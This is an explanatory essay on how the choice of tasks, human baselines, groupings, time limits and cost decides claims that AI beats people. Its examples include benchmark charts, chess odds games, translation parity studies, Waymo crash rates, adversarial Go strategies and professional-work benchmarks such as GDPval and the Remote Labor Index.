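# How the Choice of Tasks, Humans, Time and Cost Decides Whether AI Has Surpassed People

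## What does the claim that AI has surpassed humans leave unsaid?

Researchers, companies and journalists often claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has surpassed humans at some skill. The evidence is usually that the AI scored higher on a test than a group of people did. People made such claims about chess computers in the 1990s, and today most of the claims are about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

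A chart in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), compares AI with humans on eleven *benchmarks*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Each line tracks AI's scores on one benchmark up to 2025, under labels such as "Competition-level mathematics" and "PhD-level science questions", and a horizontal line at 100% marks the human score. By 2025, AI had reached or come close to the human score on most of the benchmarks. It still scored below humans on software engineering and on using a computer's screen and programs, but the gap was closing quickly.

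It takes several steps to turn a test into a labelled line on a chart. The science line, for example, starts with GPQA, a benchmark of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which borrows the benchmark, explains how these were cut to the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Both experts who checked a question had to get it right, and most of the skilled non-experts who tried it had to get it wrong, even with access to the web. A system's score is the share of the 198 that it answers correctly. In 2025 the best score reached 93%. Stanford HAI puts expert humans at 81.2%, so the line ends at about 115% of the human score.

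"PhD-level science questions" is a fair label for the questions in GPQA Diamond, but it is easy to misread as a claim about PhD-level science as a whole, which also involves choosing a problem and running an experiment. GPQA Diamond has no tasks of that sort. If the selection rule worked as described, the experts who checked the questions answered all 198 correctly, so the human score of 81.2% must come from another way of counting their answers, which the chapter does not explain. Neither 81.2% nor 100% measures how a new group of experts would do on new questions.

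### What the scaling does

The chart's vertical axis shows the best AI score of the year as a percentage of the human score. Suppose people score 95% on a test and an AI scores 98%. People miss five questions in a hundred and the AI misses two, so the AI makes 40% as many errors. The chart plots this result as 103%, which looks like a near tie.

Both calculations always show the same side ahead, because the AI makes fewer errors exactly when its score is higher. But they give different sizes for the lead, and they can rank two leads in opposite order. The table adds three real benchmarks to the invented one. MMMU consists of college-level questions with diagrams and charts, and LongBench v2, which is not on the chart, tests understanding of very long documents.

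| Benchmark | People | Best AI | AI score as a share of the human score | AI errors per 100 human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 98% | 103% | 40 |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | 93% | 115% | 37 |
| LongBench v2 | 53.7% | 57.7% | 107% | 91 |
| MMMU | 88.6% | 88.2% | just under 100% | 104 |

The AI makes nearly as many mistakes as the experts do on LongBench v2, yet that test would appear higher on the chart than the invented one.

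The ratio also has a maximum of $100 \times 100/h$ percent, where $h$ is the human score in percent. A perfect AI would reach only 105% if people score 95%, but 186% if they score 53.7%. So a line that flattens just above 100% may only mean that the AI already answers every question correctly. At the low end, guessing on GPQA Diamond scores 25%, which the chart would show as 31% of the human level.

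Where each mistake does harm, as in checking prescriptions, the error count is probably the more useful of the two numbers. But benchmarks contain faulty questions, so near the top of the scale some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the answer key.

Readers can easily lose track of the division by the human score. SWE-bench Verified asks a system to repair real faults in software, and the leading system repaired 76.8% of them as of February 2026, according to Stanford HAI. Earlier in the same chapter, Stanford HAI writes that performance on the test rose from approximately 60% to close to 100% within a year. *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), from the news site The Decoder, gave the jump as "from 60 to nearly 100 percent", which a reader would naturally take to mean that AI now repairs almost every fault. "Close to 100%" apparently means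 close to the human score, which the pages on SWE-bench never state. The appendix to Stanford HAI's full report lists the works behind the chapter but gives no human score for any of the eleven lines, so anyone who wants to undo the division has to find the human scores elsewhere.

### A gold medal and a clock

The same chapter includes a contrast that the chart leaves out. In 2025 Gemini Deep Think, a Google system, scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians, which earned it a gold medal. It worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. On ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, the top model was right 50.1% of the time (50.6% in the body of the chapter), against 90.1% for people. That would put the model at 56% on the chart's scale. Models also made larger mistakes. When they misread a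 clock, their median error ranged from about one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

The medal and the clock score belong to different systems, as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High led on clocks. The clock test also involves more than telling the time. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* requires a system to decide whether the clock shows a possible time and, if it does, to report the hours, minutes, seconds and any date in a fixed format. Further questions ask it to turn a hand through a given angle or convert the time to another zone. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, 37 of the 180 clocks show impossible times, and Grok 4 called 63.3% of all the clocks invalid, so it got some answers right without actually reading the clocks. These details don't explain away the 40-point gap, but the gap has been shrinking fast. In the earlier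 results The Decoder reported, the best model scored 13.3%.

### The choices behind a verdict

Adding a twelfth line for clocks would have made the chart look rather different without any change in the AI systems. Any claim that AI has surpassed people depends on several choices, including which tests to use. Explaining the other choices requires a few terms.

- Someone picks the tasks. A *task* is one unit of work that a person or system receives and someone scores, such as a single chemistry question or a single software fault. The picker also settles the *case mix*, the proportions of easy and hard cases behind a score. Say an AI gets 95% of easy cases right and 60% of hard ones, while people get 85% of both. If nine cases in ten are easy, the AI wins by 91.5% to 85%. If half are easy, it loses by 77.5% to 85%.
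- Someone groups the tasks. A *domain* is a named group of tasks that people treat as one skill, such as accounting. *Granularity* is how finely the work is divided before anyone gives a verdict: "mathematics" is coarse, "olympiad geometry" is finer.
- If there are several scores, a rule combines them into a *composite score*, one number for the lot. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models operate other software, gives 40% of the weight to tasks that a model carries out as an agent and 30% to conversations of several turns.
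- Someone decides which people count. A *human baseline* is the measured score of a stated group of people under stated conditions, such as the 53.7% that experts reached on LongBench v2 with a 15-minute limit.
- That limit is an example of the conditions, which also cover tools and the number of attempts. A *time budget* is the total working time that a person or system may use, over one attempt or several. Three attempts of ten minutes each make a budget of half an hour.
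- Finally there is cost. An AI that matches a translator for a tenth of the fee and one that matches her for ten times the fee get the same score on a test of quality.

A headline rarely has room for the choice of tasks, people, time and cost behind a comparison. Leaving these out is a problem when a different, equally reasonable choice would have reversed the conclusion, which does not happen with every skill.

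### Chess as the clean case

Chess needs very few of these decisions. The task is to win under rules that everyone accepts, and nobody has to grade the moves because an opponent tests them. People and computers can play each other directly, and the Elo system uses the results to rate them on a common scale. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent is expected to average $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ points a game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half.

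IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by a single point over six games in 1997, and people argued about whether the conditions had favoured the machine. That argument is over now that a program can beat a top player even with a handicap. According to The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025), the world number two, Hikaru Nakamura, lost a series of fast online games by 14 to 2 to a version of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero that started every game without one of its knights.

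A slower test followed in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes games in which the program played strong club players and masters without one of its rooks, a still larger handicap. The people had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. The program ran on a home computer, moved at the pace of fast chess and played up to twelve games at once. It won 18 of the 31 rook games, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 points, or 71%. The Elo formula converts that score into a lead of 155 points over the opponents' average rating of 2166. Even without the rook, the program therefore performed at 2321, roughly the level of a titled master.

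Time limits mattered a great deal even here. In games with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move, the same program, again without a rook, performed at 2909 against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Whether a chess program can give a master a rook and still win therefore depends on the time limit, although it can beat any human from an even start at the time limits people normally use.

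Most skills can't be tested against an opponent, as chess can. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines that grandmasters had graded chess computers' moves instead. This would have worked well for decades and then failed in the late 1990s, once the moves that grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. In much professional work, human judgement is still the only standard available. Manheim gives the example of an AI that detects a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. The test would count this as a false alarm, and only someone who followed up the patient a year later would find out that the AI was right.

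A test with a human answer key can hide an AI's superiority as easily as exaggerate it. Some fields avoid this problem because results can be checked without such a key. Mathematicians can verify a proof no matter who wrote it, and researchers can count the crashes of driverless cars. Many of the skills that people most want to compare, such as giving advice or writing a good report, can't be checked as reliably.

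### How "superhuman" was used of early language benchmarks

Language-processing researchers were using the word "superhuman" well before chatbots became popular. Most of the claims were about two benchmarks. SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the answer is a stretch of the passage. SuperGLUE combines ten tests of English comprehension into a single score. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined both of these benchmarks for natural language understanding (NLU). By then, the best systems beat the human score on six of SuperGLUE's ten tests. The human score ranked eighth on SuperGLUE's leaderboard and thirtieth on SQuAD 2.0's.

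The paper's objections concern how the human scores were obtained, and some are stronger than others. On most of the SuperGLUE tests, people answered only a sample of the questions, often 100, while the systems answered the full set. A random sample makes the human score less precise but doesn't bias it against people. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, people scored 89%. With 100 questions, chance alone can move that score by about six points in either direction, which is more than the best system's lead of 3.4 points.

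Pay looks like a more serious problem. Workers on one reading test earned $3.60 an hour, compared with $23.75 on six of the others, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the gap on that test. The tests also scored people inconsistently. Some took a majority vote of several workers, one averaged individual scores, and the first version of SQuAD compared one arbitrary worker's answer with those of the others. This last method probably made people look worse than they were. Majority voting usually makes them look better, because it cancels out individual mistakes, so the flaws did not all favour the machines.

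The answer keys contained mistakes too. One question asked what affects the motion of an object, and the key accepted "Mass of the object" but rejected "The object's mass". A system trained on thousands of similar items can learn a key's quirks, but a person has no way to guess them. The mix of questions also affected scores. On one set of trivia questions, the overall score of a system called BART depended heavily on how many familiar items the test contained. Its score fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor its answer had appeared in its training data.

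Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence for superhuman performance. They added that they could not claim that humans were still better either, because human performance had been measured poorly and nobody had compared people with AI under proper conditions.

Language models have improved a lot since 2023. The record scores that year belonged to systems that researchers had trained specially for each benchmark. ChatGPT, without such training, got 58% on a SuperGLUE test of cause and effect where people got 100%. On one benchmark of mathematical word problems, the best system scored 54.2% and people scored 87%. Two years later a general-purpose model won olympiad gold. By early 2026 the leading models had passed the human scores on SuperGLUE and GPQA Diamond. On OSWorld, which tests practical work on a computer, they had risen from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six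 points of the human score.

Some of the old objections also apply to the newer tests. Stanford HAI still lists the leaking of test questions into training data as one cause of inflated scores. On LongBench v2, the best model narrowly beat experts who had 15 minutes to work through very long documents.

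## How can splitting or merging tasks reverse the verdict on the same results?

Researchers who test an AI and a group of people on a long list of tasks can agree on every score and still reach opposite verdicts. Before they count the wins, they have to decide what counts as one task and which tasks belong together. Invented numbers show this most easily, since nobody can dispute how they were measured.

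### Ten skills in four domains

Say the list covers ten skills. Subtracting the human score from the AI's score on each skill gives these margins, in percentage points:

+20, +20, +20, +5, +5, +5, −10, −10, −10, −30

We can sort the skills into four domains, average the margins within each, and award each domain to whichever side is ahead. The table shows two ways to do this.

| Domain | First grouping | Average | Second grouping | Average |
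|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20, −10 | +5 | +20, +20, +20 | +20 |
| 2 | +20, −10 | +5 | +5, −10 | −2.5 |
| 3 | +20, −10 | +5 | +5, −10 | −2.5 |
| 4 | +5, +5, +5, −30 | −3.75 | +5, −10, −30 | −11.7 |
| AI leads in | | 3 of 4 | | 1 of 4 |

In the first grouping, each of the AI's big leads offsets one weakness. The second puts all three big leads into a domain where any one of them would have been enough to win, so they can't offset weaknesses elsewhere. Politicians do the same when they redraw electoral districts to pack the other party's voters into a single seat.

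When the ten margins are grouped into four domains, the AI can win as few as one domain or as many as three. It must win at least one because the margins add up to +15. It can't win all four because every domain's total is a multiple of five, so four wins would need a sum of at least +20. With three domains, the AI can win them all, since (+5), (+20, +5, −10, −10) and (+20, +20, +5, −10, −30) each add up to +5.

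Even if the skills are left ungrouped, the result depends on how the test designer divides them. The AI leads in six of the ten, but if the skill with the −30 margin is "reading diagrams", the designer could split it into reading graphs, maps and technical drawings. If the AI trails on all three, it now leads in six of twelve.

In practice, researchers can't group skills quite this freely, because readers would question a domain that combined olympiad geometry with copy-editing. But many skills fit more than one domain. Reading a graph could count as mathematics or vision, and drafting a contract as law or writing. A verdict by domain is therefore more convincing if the researchers fixed the domains before they saw the scores. Combining the domains into one number also requires weights, which cause problems of their own.

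### A job of twenty steps

Averages suit skills that people use separately. Many jobs are chains instead, in which one bad step spoils the result.

Take a job of 20 steps. The AI gets each step right 97% of the time. People get each step right only 95% of the time at the first try, but they notice and repair 80% of their slips. Their chance of leaving a step correct is therefore $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.99$. The chances of finishing the whole job without an error are

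$$\text{AI: } 0.97^{20} \approx 54\% \qquad \text{People: } 0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$$

The AI does better than people on the first try at every step, but it finishes far fewer jobs because people repair their slips. Without any repairs, people would finish only 36% of jobs. They overtake the AI once they repair more than 40% of their slips, which lifts their success rate per step above 97%. The AI would match people at 99% per step if it repaired two thirds of its own slips. Coding agents already do some of this when they run tests and fix what fails.

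Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. That assumption matters a great deal here. At the other extreme, all of the AI's failed steps might fall in the same 3% of jobs, perhaps because those jobs involve some unfamiliar software. The AI would then finish 97% of jobs and beat people's 82%, if their errors remained independent. Real errors probably bunch to some extent, so per-step scores can't settle which side does the whole job better. Someone has to test the whole job. (Tests of whole jobs in the professions have further difficulties.)

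### Easy cases and hard cases

In the earlier example, the AI was better at easy cases and people were better at hard ones, so the share of each decided which side won. The result can be stranger when the two sides work on different cases.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
| People | 285 of 300 (95%) | 350 of 700 (50%) | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) |

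People score higher on both easy and hard cases but more than 20 points lower overall, because they handled seven times as many hard cases. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A firm can produce figures like these when it lets software answer routine enquiries and passes the difficult ones to staff.

Applying both sets of success rates to the same mix of cases corrects the comparison. If 90% of cases are easy, people score 90.5% and the AI 85%. If 30% are easy, people score 63.5% and the AI 55%. People lead by 5 to 10 points whatever the mix. The correction works only if "easy" and "hard" mean the same thing for both sides. If people receive the hardest of the hard cases, even the corrected figures will be unfair to them.

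### Sentences and documents in translation

Machine translation provides a real example of merging tasks. In 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one translation at a time, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation gave the meaning. The best system averaged 69.0 and a professional translation 68.5.

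Hassan and colleagues claimed parity only on this test set, not for other languages or subjects. They also collected at least 1,827 ratings for each system. The large number matters because, under their definition, parity is easier to claim with a small test, which can easily miss a real difference.

Translators don't produce isolated sentences, though. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) showed the same human and machine translations to professional translators, who chose the better of the two or called a tie. They judged some of the material as single sentences in random order and some as whole news articles, which averaged about eight sentences. One group judged accuracy against the Chinese, and another judged how well the English read without seeing the Chinese.

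| Judging accuracy | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

When raters judged the accuracy of individual sentences, the machine translation was slightly ahead, but chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.244). The human translation had a statistically significant lead when they judged articles. The retest also replaced crowd workers with professionals and scores with choices between two versions, but those changes applied to the sentences too, and the sentence result was still a statistical tie. The change of verdict on accuracy therefore seems to come from judging articles instead of sentences. When raters judged only the English, they preferred the human translation for both sentences and articles.

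Some mistakes were visible only in the full articles. One six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Two of those names might seem acceptable in isolation, but a reader of the whole article would think it was about several apps. The machine was at a disadvantage because it translated each sentence without seeing the others.

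The test set also mixed two kinds of sentences. Journalists had written half of them in Chinese. The other half were English sentences that translators had put into Chinese for an earlier test, so the systems were translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more repetitive than original text. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), five raters ranked translations from each half. They ranked the human translation significantly higher when the source was originally Chinese. When it was originally English, they ranked the machine translation slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

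These experiments were small, with only four raters judging accuracy and all the texts coming from Chinese news, but a larger test supports their results. In 2018, a system for translating English into Czech beat the human translation at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. The next year, WMT used only texts originally written in English and showed raters the surrounding document. Läubli and colleagues report that the human translation then beat the same system significantly.

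### Where machine translation stands now

The 2018 claim was premature, but machine translations have since overtaken ordinary professional ones in many languages, even when raters can see the whole document. In the contest described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators marked errors and scored translations of news, social media posts, speech and fiction. The organisers chose harder texts for several of these categories. Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs for which they were available. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in ten of the 15.

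The annotators scored 13 of the pairs on a scale from 0 to 100, so these pairs can show how grouping affects real results. Gemini scored higher than the human translator in nine of the 13. The next table merges the pairs by the target language's branch of its language family.

| Branch | Gemini's score minus the human score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Slavic | English into Russian +12.9, Serbian +5.5, Czech +4.2, Ukrainian +3.0; Czech into Ukrainian +2.8 | +5.7 |
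| Indo-Aryan | English into Bhojpuri +2.3 | +2.3 |
| Chinese | English into Chinese +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Nilotic | English into Maasai +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Germanic | Czech into German +7.9; English into Icelandic −9.9 | −1.0 |
| Japanese | English into Japanese −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Finnic | English into Estonian −4.3 | −4.3 |
| Semitic | English into Egyptian Arabic −17.9 | −17.9 |

The count changes from nine of 13 to four of eight, although the scores stay the same. Both counts are accurate, but neither summarizes the results well. Different annotators scored each language, so a point in Icelandic may not equal a point in Russian. The count also includes Maasai, where Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation scored 9.6, though Kocmi and colleagues call the quality largely unusable. For someone who needs an Icelandic translation, the Icelandic result is more useful than either count.

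The quality of the human translations also varies. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined WMT tests in which annotators had marked every error. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. The exception in the earlier years was Chinese into English in 2023, the same direction as the 2018 claim. There the human translation came twelfth of 16, and annotators found errors in 87% of its passages. It was evidently a poor translation, so better machines don't explain the whole reversal. WMT's translators are professionals, but nobody checks their work as carefully as a publisher or a court would.

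The new tests may also fail to judge documents as a whole. WMT's annotators see the whole text, but they score it passage by passage, and the document's score is the average. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on English-to-Korean translations in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*. They built scrambled documents in which successive passages came from different systems, so names and tone could change from one to the next. Ten professional translators gave the coherent documents an average of 86.1 and the scrambled ones 86.9. The scoring form had no place to record the inconsistencies, but when raters saw a coherent and a scrambled extract side by side and had to pick the one by a single translator, they chose correctly 87.3% of the time.

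The form would therefore miss much of what made the difference in 2018. Current systems can translate a whole document at once, so they may well translate names consistently, but WMT's scores are poor evidence of whether they do. The comparison with human translation may also be disappearing, because any reference translations in WMT's 2026 test are machine output that people have edited or that software has selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026).

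Splitting translation into finer categories still reveals weaknesses. *HardMTBench* (2026) contains 10,000 sentence pairs from 12 specialist domains, including law and medicine. On a general test, 22 systems translating Chinese into English scored within eight points of one another. On the specialist sentences, that range roughly doubled and the systems ranked in a different order. For *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 items in 109 languages that leading systems get wrong. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for a female nurse, although holders of the men's record must be men. Zouhar and colleagues note that a low score on this benchmark is weak evidence about everyday translation, because contributors picked the items for being ones that systems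 failed on.

### Driverless cars and the roads they use

With driving, the main difficulty is the case mix. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, compares its cars with human drivers by crashes per mile. It knows how many miles its own cars have driven, but for people, researchers have to take crashes from police reports and estimate the miles.

The human miles also have to reflect the mix of roads that the driverless taxis use. City streets have junctions, cyclists and parked cars, so they produce more crashes per mile than freeways do. A human average that included a lot of freeway driving would make people look safer than they are on the streets where the taxis mostly work. As with easy and hard cases, the solution is to calculate the human crash rate separately for each type of road and area, then weight those rates by the miles the driverless cars drove there.

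The type of crash matters too. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS), summarises earlier comparisons between Waymo and human drivers. Over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, its rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark, but its rate of police-reported crashes was only 55% below. A later comparison, over 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

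It's easy to confuse the rate of one type of crash with its share of all crashes. For example, people might have 40 intersection crashes and 60 others over some distance, while driverless cars have 4 and 16 over the same distance. The other crashes would make up 60% of people's crashes and 80% of driverless cars' crashes, even though the driverless cars had 73% fewer of them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares shares, which lets it include companies that don't publish their mileage, but shares alone can't show which driver is safer.

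The latest figure is larger than any of these. By Waymo's analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The figure counts crashes involving a Waymo car, whoever was to blame. Most of the miles were probably on city streets, because Waymo began carrying the public on freeways only in late 2025.

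That is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people, but driving involves more than avoiding injuries. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, while its city service continued. The company said there were no collisions or injuries. If so, these trips added miles but no crashes to its record, which would make the cars look slightly safer when measured by injuries per mile.

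A crash rate counts a failure to recognise a closed road or obey the police only if it ends in a crash. People sometimes make these mistakes too. The freeway incidents show that the 82% figure doesn't cover these parts of driving, but without a human rate for such mistakes, they can't show that people are better at them.

### Go programs and the ring

This problem can arise even in games, where the whole task is to win. In Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones, computers passed the best humans in the years after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Free programs such as KataGo are now far stronger than any human champion in ordinary play.

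Yet people can beat the top Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to find KataGo's weaknesses. Its most successful strategy is to let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surround it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until too late to save the stones. The attack could work even when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy and convincingly beat several of the top programs without a computer's help.

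KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from these games to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes how researchers then retrained their attacking program against the improved version of December 2023 and won 65% of games. After another round of defensive training, a newer attacker won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even though KataGo was searching 16 times as deeply, at 65,536 steps a move. The original attack had won more often against the undefended program, so the training helped, but KataGo still lost more than half its games to a known strategy.

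The Elo system described earlier puts every player on a single scale, which assumes that a player who beats the champions will also beat anyone the champions can beat. The ring strategy breaks this assumption, because KataGo beats the champions but loses to people who know the strategy, even if they are no stronger overall than the champions. "Go" is two tasks here: playing ordinary opponents, and playing opponents who have studied the program for weaknesses. AI is far ahead at the first, but as of 2024 its superiority at the second wasn't secure. A test of ordinary games would almost never include a ring, so it would miss the weakness.

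Which task matters depends on how the program will be used. Someone who wants a training partner can ignore the ring, but someone who wants a program to guard a computer network should care mostly about the second kind of test, because opponents there look for weaknesses.

### When no grouping changes the verdict

However the skills are grouped, people can't win more domains than the number of skills in which they lead, because a group's average can favour them only if the group contains at least one such skill. In the example of ten skills, people lead in four, so they could win at most four domains. If the −30 were their only lead, they could win at most one.

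If people lead in no skill, every grouping and every set of weights favours the AI, as long as both sides face the same cases. The comparison in the example of easy and hard cases went wrong because the AI and the people faced different cases.

In the twenty-step job, the AI led at every first try and still lost, so a lead on each step of a chain guarantees a lead on the whole job only under extra conditions. It does if the researchers score each step after any repairs and the steps are independent, because the chance of completing the job is then the product of the chances of completing each step. If errors cluster, that guarantee fails, and only a test of the complete job can show which side is ahead. But when the AI leads on every subtask and also on their combination, with both sides working on the same cases, splitting or merging those subtasks can't reverse the verdict.

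## Does matching professionals on tasks mean matching them at their jobs?

In autumn 2025, researchers released two tests of professional work that gave very different pictures of how close AI was to doing people's jobs. On one, the best AI produced work as good as a professional's nearly half the time. On the other, the best AI finished 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. Scores on both have risen a lot since then, but the gap between them is still very large. The second test uses bigger pieces of work, which give an AI more chances to make a mistake, as in the twenty-step job, but this explains only part of the gap.

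### Single assignments

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The benchmark covers the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). These occupations range from lawyers and nurses to film editors and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work.

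Graders compare unlabelled work from an AI and from a professional in their own occupation. The *win-or-tie rate* is the share of comparisons in which they rate the AI's work as good as or better than the professional's. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, 47.6%, on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. Claude is made by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, so favouritism is less of a worry. However, the graders could sometimes guess which work came from an AI, and Grok's work occasionally included the model's name.

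GDPval scores rose quickly. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 conference poster *GDPval* reported a top score of about 74%. Brand and Burnham's review for the research group Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), attributes that score to GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins and 14% ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* then reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026), OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra.

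Because ties count in the AI's favour, an AI that only equals the professionals would score above 50%. If two professionals are equally good and graders call a tie in a share $t$ of comparisons, each has a win-or-tie rate of $(1+t)/2$, which is 57% when 14% of comparisons are ties. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, so its win-or-tie rate was 74%, well above 57%.

Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. Other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, and most often they called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or catastrophic. GPT-5 lost roughly six in ten comparisons at the time, so perhaps 18% of all its work was unfit for use.

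### Whole projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the other test, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include 3D product models, architectural drawings, animations and music. They took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5.

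An AI receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Three evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work meets the professional standard.

The agent Manus had the best rate at launch, 2.5%, or six projects. Those projects were worth $1,720, which was 1.2% of the whole set's $143,991. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

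The agents may have been capable of more than these scores show. Brand and Burnham report that the first evaluations gave agents one hour per project and left out much of the relevant software. In later runs, agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised drafts. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that under these conditions Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, by July 2026. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The best rate is probably higher now, because Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

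Even Fable 5's better-looking work often failed on details. It redesigned an engagement ring far more convincingly than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work.

### How much of the gap comes from size

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so different dates alone don't explain the gap.

The average freelance project takes a person about four times as long as the average GDPval task, which takes about seven hours. Suppose a project were four such tasks in a row, and GPT-5.5 had an independent 84.9% chance of getting each one right. It would complete

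$$0.849^4 \approx 52\%$$

of projects. To bring the figure down to 6.3% by chaining alone, a project would need about 17 tasks. Four tasks in a row would give 6.3% only if the chance of success on each were about 50%, so GPT-5.5 must also be finding the work itself harder, or facing a stricter standard.

The results within each test also suggest that size is a weak explanation. On GDPval, win rates are highest for tasks of under two hours and fall steadily as tasks get longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success was flat or slightly higher on projects that took people longer. If size were the main obstacle, AI should have done well on the shorter projects.

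A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, supports the same conclusion. It comes from the data company Mercor and has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham compared all three benchmarks in February 2026.

| | APEX-Agents | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 2 hours | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Main kind of work | Finance, consulting, law | Research and writing | Design, video, audio, 3D models |
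| Usual output | Text answers | Office documents | Many specialised formats |
| Who judges | An AI with a list of criteria | Experts who compare two versions | People who compare two versions |
| Best score, February 2026 | 30% | 74% | 4% |

The test with the shortest tasks came in the middle. Its makers revised tasks to make them harder for AI and buried the relevant files among unrelated ones, so its lower score isn't surprising. (Fable 5.1 has since scored 55.7% on the investment-banking tasks, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*.)

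The type of work probably accounts for more of the gap than size does. The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika and colleagues, included only projects whose results evaluators could see or hear in a web viewer, which favoured multimedia work. It excluded back-end programming, for example, although coding is one of AI's strengths. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

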